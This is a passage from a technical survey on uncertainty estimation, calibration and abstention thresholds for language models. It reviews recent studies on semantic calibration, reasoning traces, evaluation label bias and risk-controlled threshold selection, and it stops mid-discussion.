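All of the scores described so far depend on how a model distributes its probability, which in turn depends on training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then put most models through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and often rewards correct or well-liked answers. Many models also write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Post-training and written reasoning can both change how likely an answer is to be wrong when samples agree or token probabilities are high.

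### Agreement as a calibrated probability

If seven of ten samples mean "Canberra", the Bayes risk is 0.3. This equals the actual error rate only if answers with a 70% share are right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call this property semantic calibration. They measure it in four steps:

1. Sample 50 answers to each question at temperature 1.
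2. Map each answer to its meaning. In mathematics, this is usually the final number or expression. For other questions, a second language model judges which answers agree.
3. Record the share of the commonest meaning, which is the model's semantic confidence, and whether that meaning matches the reference answer.
4. Compare confidence with accuracy across all questions in the dataset.

In exact terms, the probability of a meaning k is the total probability of the strings that express it,

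π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all strings z with meaning k.

The model is calibrated if, for every c, the most probable meaning k* is correct on a fraction c of the questions x for which π(k* | x) = c.

The definition applies to the most common answer, so a system that returns a single random sample can have a different error rate. Suppose the confidence is 0.70 on a group of questions and the most common answer is right on 70% of them. A random sample has a 70% chance of being right on those questions and at most a 30% chance on the rest, so it is right at most 58% of the time overall (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

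### Why next-token training might produce it

Next-token training makes no explicit use of meanings, so it isn't obvious why a base model should be calibrated over them. Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the training loss, which is the average negative log probability of real text.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.70 on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could multiply the probability of every string with the commonest meaning by 0.643 and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. Its confidence would fall to 0.60, and its average loss would fall by

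0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats per question.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. This result does not show that training finds the useful adjustments. For that, they assume that pretraining corrects any error that a small, easily learned change would fix, and they have only partial proofs of this assumption.

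An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can make it one token at a time. In the example, let g be the chance, once the model has written a given token, that its answer will have the most common meaning. The model must multiply that token's probability by 1 − 0.357g and then rescale. If the most common answer is Canberra, the opening "Canberra" has g = 1 and a factor of 0.643, while "Sydney" has g = 0 and a factor of 1. The opening "The" could lead to either city, so it has g = 0.7 and a factor of 0.75. After rescaling, its probability is unchanged, and the model makes the adjustment later, when it chooses the city.

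The model can do this only if it can estimate, before writing anything, how its answers will be distributed across different meanings. It doesn't need to identify which answer is true. This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training with rewards can break calibration because it doesn't minimize the pretraining loss. Chain of thought can also break it because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it in advance.

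Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and three answer styles, for 15 combinations. They trained a small adapter on each model to output the distribution of its final answers directly from the question. Calibration was poor where the adapter did badly, which happened in the chain-of-thought combinations and with the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. Since most of these cases involve reasoning, the correlation between adapter performance and calibration could reflect some other effect of reasoning. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are better evidence for the theory because they involve no reasoning.

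### Base and post-trained models

The main tests covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. The models came mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They answered questions from GSM8K, TriviaQA, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each prompt contained five worked examples in the required style: a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought.

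Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Models were about as well calibrated when they answered in full sentences as in short phrases. This fits the theory, because wording doesn't affect the distribution over meanings.

The table gives calibration errors on OpenMathInstruct-2 for three sizes of Qwen3, a 2025 model family. The error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.02 means a gap of about two percentage points.

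| Model | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Post-trained, phrase | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The contrast between base and post-trained models is large, but the errors near 0.95 look suspicious. An error that high means the model gave almost the same answer each time it was asked the same question and was wrong on about 95% of the questions. Formatting may be part of the cause, because Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when the prompt called for a short phrase. The researchers discarded responses that were too long, so the remaining ones may not have been typical.

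Nakkiran and colleagues provide cleaner evidence by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example responses, and one that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor preferred responses over rejected ones. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining, and that version stayed fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse in the DPO version. The comparison covers only one model family, but it suggests that the training objective matters more for calibration than whether the model follows instructions.

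Training a model with rewards for correct answers can make it overconfident. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being correct and answer B has a 40% chance. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If training instead gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that picks A with probability q has an expected reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, so a model that maximizes reward always answers A. All its samples agree, even though it is wrong 40% of the time.

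Full sharpening of this kind harms ranking as well as calibration. A question whose best answer has a 90% chance of being right would also get unanimous samples, so no threshold on agreement could separate it from the 60% question. Partial sharpening is less harmful because it can preserve the ranking. If training only squares the probabilities and rescales them, confidences of 0.60 and 0.90 become 0.69 and 0.99, which are too high but still in the right order. Calibration error alone doesn't distinguish full from partial sharpening, so a high error doesn't establish that agreement is useless for abstention.

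Calibration also limits how often a model can be confidently wrong. If a base model is calibrated on a dataset, its unanimous answers must almost always be right. The theory guarantees this only for questions that resemble the training data in the relevant way. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the misconceptions in TruthfulQA to be an exception, which is consistent with the low semantic entropy of wrong answers on that dataset.

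### Chain of thought makes base models underconfident

Base models that reasoned before answering were poorly calibrated on both mathematics datasets. Unexpectedly, their accuracy was higher than their confidence. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up well below 100% of the answers.

This underconfidence depends on which answer the system returns. Suppose that on every question, 60% of the reasoning traces give the correct answer and the rest give various wrong ones. If the system returns the most common answer, it is always right, so a confidence of 0.60 is 40 percentage points too low. If it returns the answer from one randomly chosen trace, it is right 60% of the time, so a confidence of 0.60 is correct.

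Post-trained models with chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. In the Qwen3 table, reasoning made calibration worse for the base models and better for the post-trained ones, though the high errors for direct answers make the result for post-trained models less certain. The claim that chain of thought breaks calibration is therefore too strong in general, but it is better supported for base models, whose direct answers were well calibrated.

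### Why the answer token looks certain after reasoning

The model's uncertainty about an answer doesn't disappear when it reasons. Much of it moves from the answer to the reasoning. Suppose a model writes ten reasoning traces for a mathematics problem. Six end in 42 and four end in 36, and the model gives the final number a probability of 0.99 in every trace. If the other 1% belongs to a single alternative, the entropy at the answer token is

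−(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.06 nats

in all ten traces. The entropy over the ten answers is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67 nats.

By the chain rule for entropy, the trace has already resolved the other 0.62 nats (computed from unrounded values) when the model reaches the answer, so a score that uses only the answer token misses more than 90% of the uncertainty.

If the correct answer is 42, the four wrong responses have the same answer probability as the six correct ones, so the answer token's probability has an AUROC of 0.5 on these responses. Once a trace has derived 36, the token "36" is almost certain to follow, whether or not it is correct.

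### Evidence from vision-language models

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this effect in models that answer questions about images. They tested Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio (0 for a random ordering, 1 for a perfect one) for Qwen3-VL-8B, first when answering directly, then when prompted to reason. The last column is for a version of the model trained to reason. Agreement is the share of ten samples that match the most common answer.

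| Dataset | Score | Direct answer | Prompted reasoning | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | Sequence likelihood | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| | P(True) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| | Agreement | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | Sequence likelihood | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| | P(True) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| | Agreement | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | Sequence likelihood | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
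| | P(True) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| | Agreement | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Oxford Pets (breed recognition) | Sequence likelihood | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| | P(True) | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| | Agreement | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

With reasoning, likelihood became a worse predictor of errors on all four datasets, even where the answers improved. On MathVista, accuracy rose from 64% with direct answers to 80% with the reasoning-trained model, while likelihood became no better than a random ordering. Agreement became a better predictor on three datasets and predicted errors very well on MathVista.

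Welch and colleagues describe agreement as reliable across all datasets, but the Oxford Pets results contradict this, since agreement's ratio fell by half there. Reasoning also lowered accuracy slightly on that task. Scoring a direct answer by its likelihood or by P(True) worked best, and ranked errors better than any score did after reasoning. Agreement wasn't always the best score elsewhere either. For example, with the reasoning-trained model on MMMU-Pro, the average negative log-likelihood of ten sampled answers did better, with a ratio of 0.56.

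To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA responses in which the final answer also appeared in the reasoning trace, masked each mention of it in the trace, and recomputed the likelihood of the same final answer. The prediction-rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, almost the 0.50 of direct answers. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answers stayed fixed, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement.

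This is strong evidence that mentions of the answer inflate its probability. It also suggests a score that needs only one additional pass through the model, using the masked trace. But the method depends on finding every mention of the answer, which is difficult when the answer is a common word or a single letter. On MathVista, masking random tokens greatly reduced ranking quality, probably because it removed steps that the calculation needed.

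The same loss of information would occur if the ten traces in the previous example came from a text-only model, because the mechanism doesn't depend on images. The text-only work that Welch and colleagues cite measures other things. For example, Yoon and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues tested text-only models with and without reasoning, but they measured the calibration of agreement, not how well answer-token probabilities rank errors. The expectation that likelihood also ranks errors less well in text-only reasoning models therefore rests more on the mechanism than on a matching experiment. A developer can check it by scoring direct and reasoned answers to the same questions.

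### Entropy along the reasoning trace

Much of the uncertainty is in the reasoning, so a system can look for it there. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 responses to each MATH500 problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 model, recorded the token entropy at every position, and compared three summaries of each response.

| Summary of token entropy | Mean, correct responses | Mean, wrong responses | AUROC |
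|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.746 |
| Largest rise between neighboring tokens | 1.91 | 2.66 | 0.724 |
| Peak | 3.15 | 3.79 | 0.677 |

Average token-level uncertainty performed best and peak uncertainty performed worst. Correct responses also had high peaks, since a model can be uncertain between two valid methods or two ways to phrase a step. A threshold on the peak would therefore flag many correct solutions.

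Ding and colleagues also compared correct and wrong responses to the same problem. On 88% of the 463 problems that had both, the wrong responses had higher mean entropy. The relative increase averaged 112%, but the median was 84%, so some problems with very large increases raise the average.

The position of the uncertainty is also useful. REWIND finds the token with the highest entropy and looks up to five tokens back for the largest rise in entropy. It then moves back to a nearby delimiter, such as a full stop, and has the model rewrite everything after it. A rule based on the likelihoods of the old and new versions determines which one is kept. Ding and colleagues added this step to a method that already rewrote responses from random points and solved 72.6% of MATH500 on its own. Accuracy rose to 73.2% with an extra rewrite from a random delimiter, 74.2% with one from the entropy peak,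 75.2% with one from a random point near the peak, and 77.6% with one from the largest rise. The last two results differ by only about 12 problems out of 500, so the evidence for rewriting from somewhere near the peak is stronger than the evidence for starting at the largest rise.

Manual inspection of the failures showed that the model was confidently wrong, with no clear entropy spike, on 7.6% of all problems. On another 14.8%, entropy spiked but the rewrite didn't fix the error. About a third of the 22.4% of problems that remained unsolved therefore had no clear spike.

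Other work looks at how entropy changes over a trace. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, report that correct traces have larger and more frequent drops in entropy than wrong ones. They add up the drops during the reasoning phase,

Σₜ max(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − ε, 0) / log(T + 1),

where T is the length of the reasoning and ε excludes very small changes. During training, a correct answer earns a bonus that grows with this sum, while a wrong answer earns no bonus.

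The sum of the entropy drops mostly measures how much the entropy fluctuates, not how much uncertainty the model has resolved overall. If entropy goes from 1.5 to 0.2, up to 1.2 and down to 0.1, the drops add up to 2.4, but the net decrease is only 1.4. Over a long trace, total drops and total rises must be almost equal, because their difference can't exceed the entropy of a single token.

This also weakens Jiang and colleagues' check for whether models create artificial swings to earn the bonus. They report that the ratio of rises to drops stayed near 1, but simple arithmetic keeps it there. They also report that the number of changes in direction fell from 1,013 to 610 per trace, but responses shortened from 2,281 to 1,324 tokens, so the number of changes per token stayed about the same (0.44 and 0.46). Their evidence that drops accompany correct answers comes from average curves for AIME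 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Such curves can differ clearly even when the individual traces overlap too much for a threshold to separate them.

Ding and colleagues describe *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu and colleagues, 2026) as a method that combines token confidences to filter reasoning traces or stop them early. Measuring confidence locally can help because an average over a long trace hides a short uncertain passage. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a 2,000-token trace have an entropy of 3 nats and the rest have 0.1. The mean over the whole trace is 0.13 nats, barely above 0.1, but the mean over a 100-token window containing the passage is 0.68. However, the lowest local confidence, like the entropy peak, is sensitive to length, because a longer trace has more chances to contain an uncertain passage.

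### How much length and difficulty explain

A peak score, like a stopping rule that checks every token, flags long solutions more often than short ones, even if their tokens are no more uncertain. The mean doesn't automatically grow with length, so length alone is less likely to explain its higher AUROC.

Length could still contribute if a model that makes a mistake then writes a long, uncertain continuation. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that for Llama-3.1-8B, length predicted errors on the same problem set far better than mean entropy did, so the 0.746 figure for mean entropy does not hold in general. They averaged entropy over many candidates, whereas Ding and colleagues scored single responses, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Comparing responses of equal length would be a better test.

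Welch and colleagues found that longer reasoning traces in vision-language models were associated with lower confidence, after accounting for whether the answer was correct. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't explain these models' inflated answer probabilities. They also cite Devic and colleagues (2025), who proposed using trace length as an uncertainty signal for reasoning models.

Problem difficulty is easier to rule out as an explanation for REWIND's paired result, because both responses answer the same problem. The AUROC of 0.746 compares responses across problems, so it partly reflects which problems are hard. That is acceptable if the system only decides which questions to decline, since it should decline hard questions more often, but it matters if the system has to choose between several responses to one question. The curves by Jiang and colleagues pool traces from different problems,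 so easy problems contribute more of the correct traces, and difficulty could produce much of the gap.

The paired problems also favor entropy because the sample contains few that the model always failed. The same model gave both right and wrong answers on 463 of the 500 problems. Ding and colleagues grouped the problems by the number of correct responses and found that wrong responses had lower entropy on problems the model rarely solved, so entropy was least able to reveal wrong answers there.

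## Comparing the signals on a fair test

Published rankings of the signals contradict one another. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy did much better than P(True) and string entropy, while Aichberger and colleagues found that the likelihood of one greedy answer did slightly better than semantic entropy. Some of this disagreement is real, because the studies used different models, questions and answer styles. The rest can come from mistakes in the correctness function, the procedure that labels each answer right or wrong. These mistakes can favor one signal even when every signal scores the same answers.

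### Random and shared errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what labeling errors do to AUROC. Let a be the share of answers labeled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labeled wrong that really are wrong. If the labeling errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

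measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) · (true AUROC − 0.5).

With a = b = 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every signal's AUROC moves toward 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same as long as a + b exceeds 1, apart from chance variation in a small sample.

The size of the shift depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the correctness function flips 10% of the labels at random. If the model gets half the questions right, a and b are both 0.9. If it gets 90% right, half of the answers labeled "wrong" are right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.65. Label noise alone can therefore make a signal look worse on a more accurate model.

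The ranking becomes unreliable when the score and the correctness function share a bias. The measured AUROC is too high if the function marks wrong answers as correct when the score rates them as certain, or marks correct answers as wrong when the score rates them as uncertain. The opposite pattern makes the AUROC too low.

Suppose a test set has four answers: a short right one, a short wrong one, a long right one and a long wrong one. The uncertainty score is the answer's length. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, and a pair scores 1 if the right answer has the lower uncertainty, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. The short right answer paired with the long wrong one scores 1, the long right answer paired with the short wrong one scores 0, and the two pairs of equal length score ½ each. The AUROC is (1 + 0 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.5, so length carries no information about which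 answers are right.

Now suppose the correctness function marks the long right answer wrong, so that only the short right answer is still labeled right. It ties with the short wrong answer and ranks above both long ones, so the AUROC is (½ + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.83. A score that assigns more confidence to long answers, as the mean log probability tends to, would have an AUROC of 0.17 on the same labels.

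If the function had instead marked the short correct answer as wrong, length would have scored 0.17. If a function makes both mistakes equally often, length scores 0.5 on average, so random errors don't favor any signal.

### Why word overlap rejects long answers

The mistake in this example is typical of word overlap, which penalizes extra words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Its F1 version is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in both texts. Against the reference "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2/7, or 0.29. The answer is marked wrong at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3, which researchers have used with overlap scores, and correct at 0.1.

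The problem persists in recent work. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) still counts an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5.

Santilli and colleagues measured the effect with seven correctness functions, eight uncertainty methods, four question sets, and four models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters each. The models answered each question in one short, complete sentence. The correctness functions included word overlap, embedding similarity, and two judge models. One judge was a prompted Qwen2.5-72B, and the other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree.

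Answer length alone competed well with the uncertainty methods when answers were scored by word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when language models judged the answers. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and correctness probes also changed greatly. Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer, so it shares word overlap's length bias. Santilli and colleagues suggest that this may explain why sequence probability ranked high in an earlier benchmark.

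To find out which labels to trust, four annotators checked each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The judging models' labels agreed best with the annotators', didn't depend on answer length, and needed no careful choice of threshold. The next best function was ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer in order. Recall doesn't penalize a correct answer for extra words, but it also gives full marks to "Canberra or Sydney" when the reference is "Canberra".

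*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that detectors' measured performance dropped steeply when a judging model graded the answers instead of word overlap. But it reports that answer length can match complex detectors, so the link between length and error isn't always an artifact of the labels, and some models do write longer answers when they are wrong.

### Judging models can share errors too

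Using a model to judge answers removes the length bias but can introduce another. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model labels the answers and supplies the uncertainty score, its errors in the two roles are likely to correlate. P(True) is the clearest case, because a factual error the model has learned can make it mark the same wrong answer as correct in both roles, which would make P(True) look better than it is.

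The reference answer limits this risk because the judge only has to decide whether two texts match, but a shared tendency still matters when the match is debatable. Semantic entropy is exposed to this problem through the model that groups the samples. If this model and the judge both treat "central nervous system" as the same answer as "brain", the samples form one group with zero entropy, and the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. Both mistakes raise semantic entropy's AUROC. Using a judge from a different model family makes such overlaps less likely, but they can still occur because models from different developers learn from similar text.

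The human labels reproduce any errors in the references, because the annotators had to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge.

### Choosing the labels to suit the method

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a researcher could gain by picking a convenient correctness function. It counted how often each of 14 scores ranked in the top three across combinations of model and question set, once with labels from a range of judging models and once with the correctness function that suited that score best. The table shows seven of the 14 scores. A score with no advantage would reach the top three about 21% of the time.

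| Score | Top three, judging models | Top three, most favorable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized semantic entropy | 56% | 67% |
| G-NLL (greedy likelihood) | 38% | 69% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |

By choosing the right labels, a researcher could present G-NLL, normalized semantic entropy or even answer length as a leading method. G-NLL gains more from this choice than most methods do. The paper deserves credit for reporting this, since three of its four authors proposed G-NLL.

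One cause was that standard implementations of ROUGE-2 and BLEU return zero when either text is shorter than the longest word sequence they compare, which is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. Most reference answers in these question sets have only one or two words, so an exact match can score zero.

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose several remedies:

- **Several judges.** Label the answers with different judging models and prompts, compute the AUROC separately for each set of labels, and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate reached 0.04, as large as many published differences between methods. Four judges roughly halved it, and more than ten added little. All the judging in the study cost about $40.
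- **Tasks with exact checks.** Unit tests can verify code, and a program can check whether a text meets stated constraints, such as containing a given word.
- **Unusual or damaged inputs.** Test whether uncertainty rises when a question has no answer, or when the words of the accompanying passage are shuffled.
- **Elo ratings.** Treat each combination of model and dataset as a game between two scores. As in chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one.

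Averaging the judges' scores reduces random variation, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Exact checks can remove that bias, although results on code and constrained writing may be weak evidence about factual questions. The tests with damaged inputs measure something slightly different from abstention, because a model may still answer correctly after the words are shuffled. Elo ratings discard the size of each win, so a lead of 0.001 in AUROC counts as much as one of 0.10.

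The experiments used 2024 models with up to 70 billion parameters. No score was best on every task. P(True) didn't excel at any task, while G-NLL did well on code. The paper also concludes that length normalization hurts performance on nearly every task except detecting shuffled text. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the table, where normalization raises semantic entropy's result from 13% to 56%.

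### Results by task and model

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison that includes all four signals. It tested 21 methods, 16 of them on answers given without written reasoning. The models were Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024 or 2025. The tasks were TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems checked by unit tests.

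The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA for the four small models, with the similarity-based degree score included for comparison.

| Model | Mean token entropy | Sequence likelihood | Mean likelihood | Semantic entropy | Degree score | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
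| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

On the same questions, P(True) is the best of these scores for Qwen3-4B but no better than guessing for Llama-3.2-3B. Semantic entropy scores about 0.2 higher than sequence likelihood on the larger Llama model and 0.1 lower on the larger Qwen model. A developer who used one family's ranking to choose a signal for the other would therefore choose badly.

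On HumanEval, P(True) scored 0.70 and 0.64 for the two Qwen3 models, compared with 0.53 and 0.47 for semantic entropy. P(True) scored only 0.36 for Llama-3.2-1B. Because HumanEval has so few problems, each value has a standard error of about 0.05. Semantic entropy may do poorly on code because its grouping step relies on a model trained to compare sentences rather than programs.

On GSM8K, the AUROCs for Qwen3-4B (0.61 for sequence likelihood and 0.64 for P(True)) aren't comparable, because P(True) must have been tested on a different and more accurate set of answers. Ou and colleagues also report the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more and more of them, which was 6% for likelihood and 38% for P(True). Semantic entropy ranked the answers almost at random and averaged 4%, so only about 4% of the answers can have been right. Even a perfect ranking of such answers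 would average only about 17%, well below the 38% for P(True).

Ou and colleagues conclude that the degree score and a closely related score consistently outperform the other methods. The averages support this, but Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA is a clear exception. Their overall ranking also averages seven measures, three of which assess calibration, which matters little to a developer who tunes a threshold on labeled answers.

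Larger models give an equally mixed picture. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports these AUROCs for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model:

| Question set | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Degree-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.743 | 0.614 | 0.644 |
| NQ (Google searches) | 0.715 | 0.646 | 0.697 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.895 | 0.625 | 0.564 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 0.632 | 0.754 | 0.766 |

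P(True) ranks first on three datasets and last on SimpleQA. This may be because the model has plenty of knowledge to check answers about school science but little to check obscure facts, where its guesses tend to vary from sample to sample.

### Several right answers and ambiguous questions

The type of question can matter more than the choice of signal. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions each. The first version has a single right answer. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out essential context, so the right response is to ask for clarification. They tested 16 methods on GPT-4.1 and four open models from 2024 and 2025 with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using GPT-5 as the judge.

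The table gives prediction-rejection ratios (higher is better), averaged over the five models. The study used confidence stated in words instead of P(True). The last column mixes single-answer questions with ambiguous ones.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
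| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Token entropy, likelihood and semantic entropy are within 0.03 of each other in every column, but all three lose at least 0.13 when the questions change. If a model names the Royalists in half its samples and the Parliamentarians in the other half, its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats even though both answers are correct. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because the two answers mean different things. A test set of only single-answer trivia will therefore overstate how well any of these scores works on mixed questions.

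### Results by answer length

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares families of methods at different answer lengths, using models that process images as well as text. Self-evaluation worked well on short factual answers, where the model has only one fact to judge. On long answers, methods that compare the meanings of sampled answers had the best AUROC, up to 0.74, but P(True) did best on the paper's coverage measure. Token-level scores did worse on long answers because the correctness of a long answer depends little on any one token. The semantic methods took 6 to 11 times as much computation.

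This pattern fits the earlier results on text, but image questions add uncertainty about what the picture shows. Evidence on text alone is more limited because Ou and colleagues vary the task but not the length of the answer.

### A short test procedure

The ranking changes with the model and the questions, so developers need to run their own comparison. The following steps avoid the main errors described above.

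1. **Use real questions and one fixed set of answers.** Collect several hundred questions from the intended use, including ambiguous ones and ones with several right answers. Generate one answer to each with the final prompt and settings, and have every signal score those same answers. With 300 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03.
2. **Label with several judges.** Give each judge the reference answer. Choose judges from different model families, and leave out the model under test and the model that groups samples for semantic entropy.
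3. **Check the judges by hand.** Have people label 100 to 200 of the answers. Look at whether the judges' mistakes are more common among long answers, or among answers that one of the signals rates as certain.
4. **Add answer length as a competitor.** A signal that can't beat the token count isn't worth its cost.
5. **Measure differences on the same questions.** Draw 1,000 random samples of the questions with replacement, and compute the difference in AUROC between two signals on each. The range that contains the middle 95% of these differences shows whether the lead could be chance. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses this method to compare signals with token count.
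6. **Repeat the comparison within groups.** The same paper splits answers into five groups of similar length. This fails if most answers run to the token limit, as 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's did on one of its test sets. Separate results for each type of question show whether one easy type accounts for a signal's lead.
7. **Compare risk-coverage curves near the intended coverage.** Two signals with the same AUROC can have different error rates there. Keep a separate set of labeled questions for setting the threshold.

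## Setting the threshold when some errors are confident

After choosing a signal, a developer still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Developers usually fix a target, such as "at most 5% of the returned answers are wrong", and have the model answer as many questions as the target allows. Confident errors limit how strict that target can be.

### Choosing the loosest threshold that meets the target

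Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, use a simple procedure:

1. Set aside a calibration set, which consists of labeled questions that played no part in training the signal.
2. For each possible threshold, compute the error rate among the answers the system would return. Choose the loosest threshold at which this rate doesn't exceed the target.
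3. Apply that threshold to new labeled questions and compare the realized error rate with the target.

In the earlier example of ten answers, a 20% target leads to the threshold that accepts A to F, where one answer in six is wrong. The search has to cover every threshold because loosening the threshold can lower the error rate among returned answers as well as raise it. A search that started with the strictest threshold and stopped at the first one that missed the target would stop at answer C and accept only A and B. As *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out, the standard theorem of conformal risk control doesn't apply directly to this error rate, because it assumes a loss that moves in only one direction.

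One error in six answers is also weak evidence about the true error rate. If that rate were 58%, a sample of six would still contain at most one error about 5% of the time. A safer rule computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold and compares this bound, instead of the observed rate, with the target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies this rule to any uncertainty score.

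Under this bound, strict targets require a lot of labeled data. To show with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold has an error rate of at most 5%, a developer needs 59 accepted answers with no errors, 93 with one error, or 124 with two. If the system accepts 40% of questions, getting 59 accepted answers takes about 150 labeled questions.

Testing many thresholds on the same questions requires more data, because one of them may pass by luck. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed chance of failure by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the 5% chance becomes 0.25% for each, and the number of error-free answers required rises from 59 to 117. The paper also describes an alternative that needs less calibration data: pick one threshold on a development set and test only that one on the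 calibration set.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that choosing the loosest passing threshold can miss the target even with a small safety margin. They examined an earlier rule called LEC. If k of m accepted answers are wrong and the target is α, LEC requires

k − α · m ≤ −1, which is the same as (k + 1)/m ≤ α.

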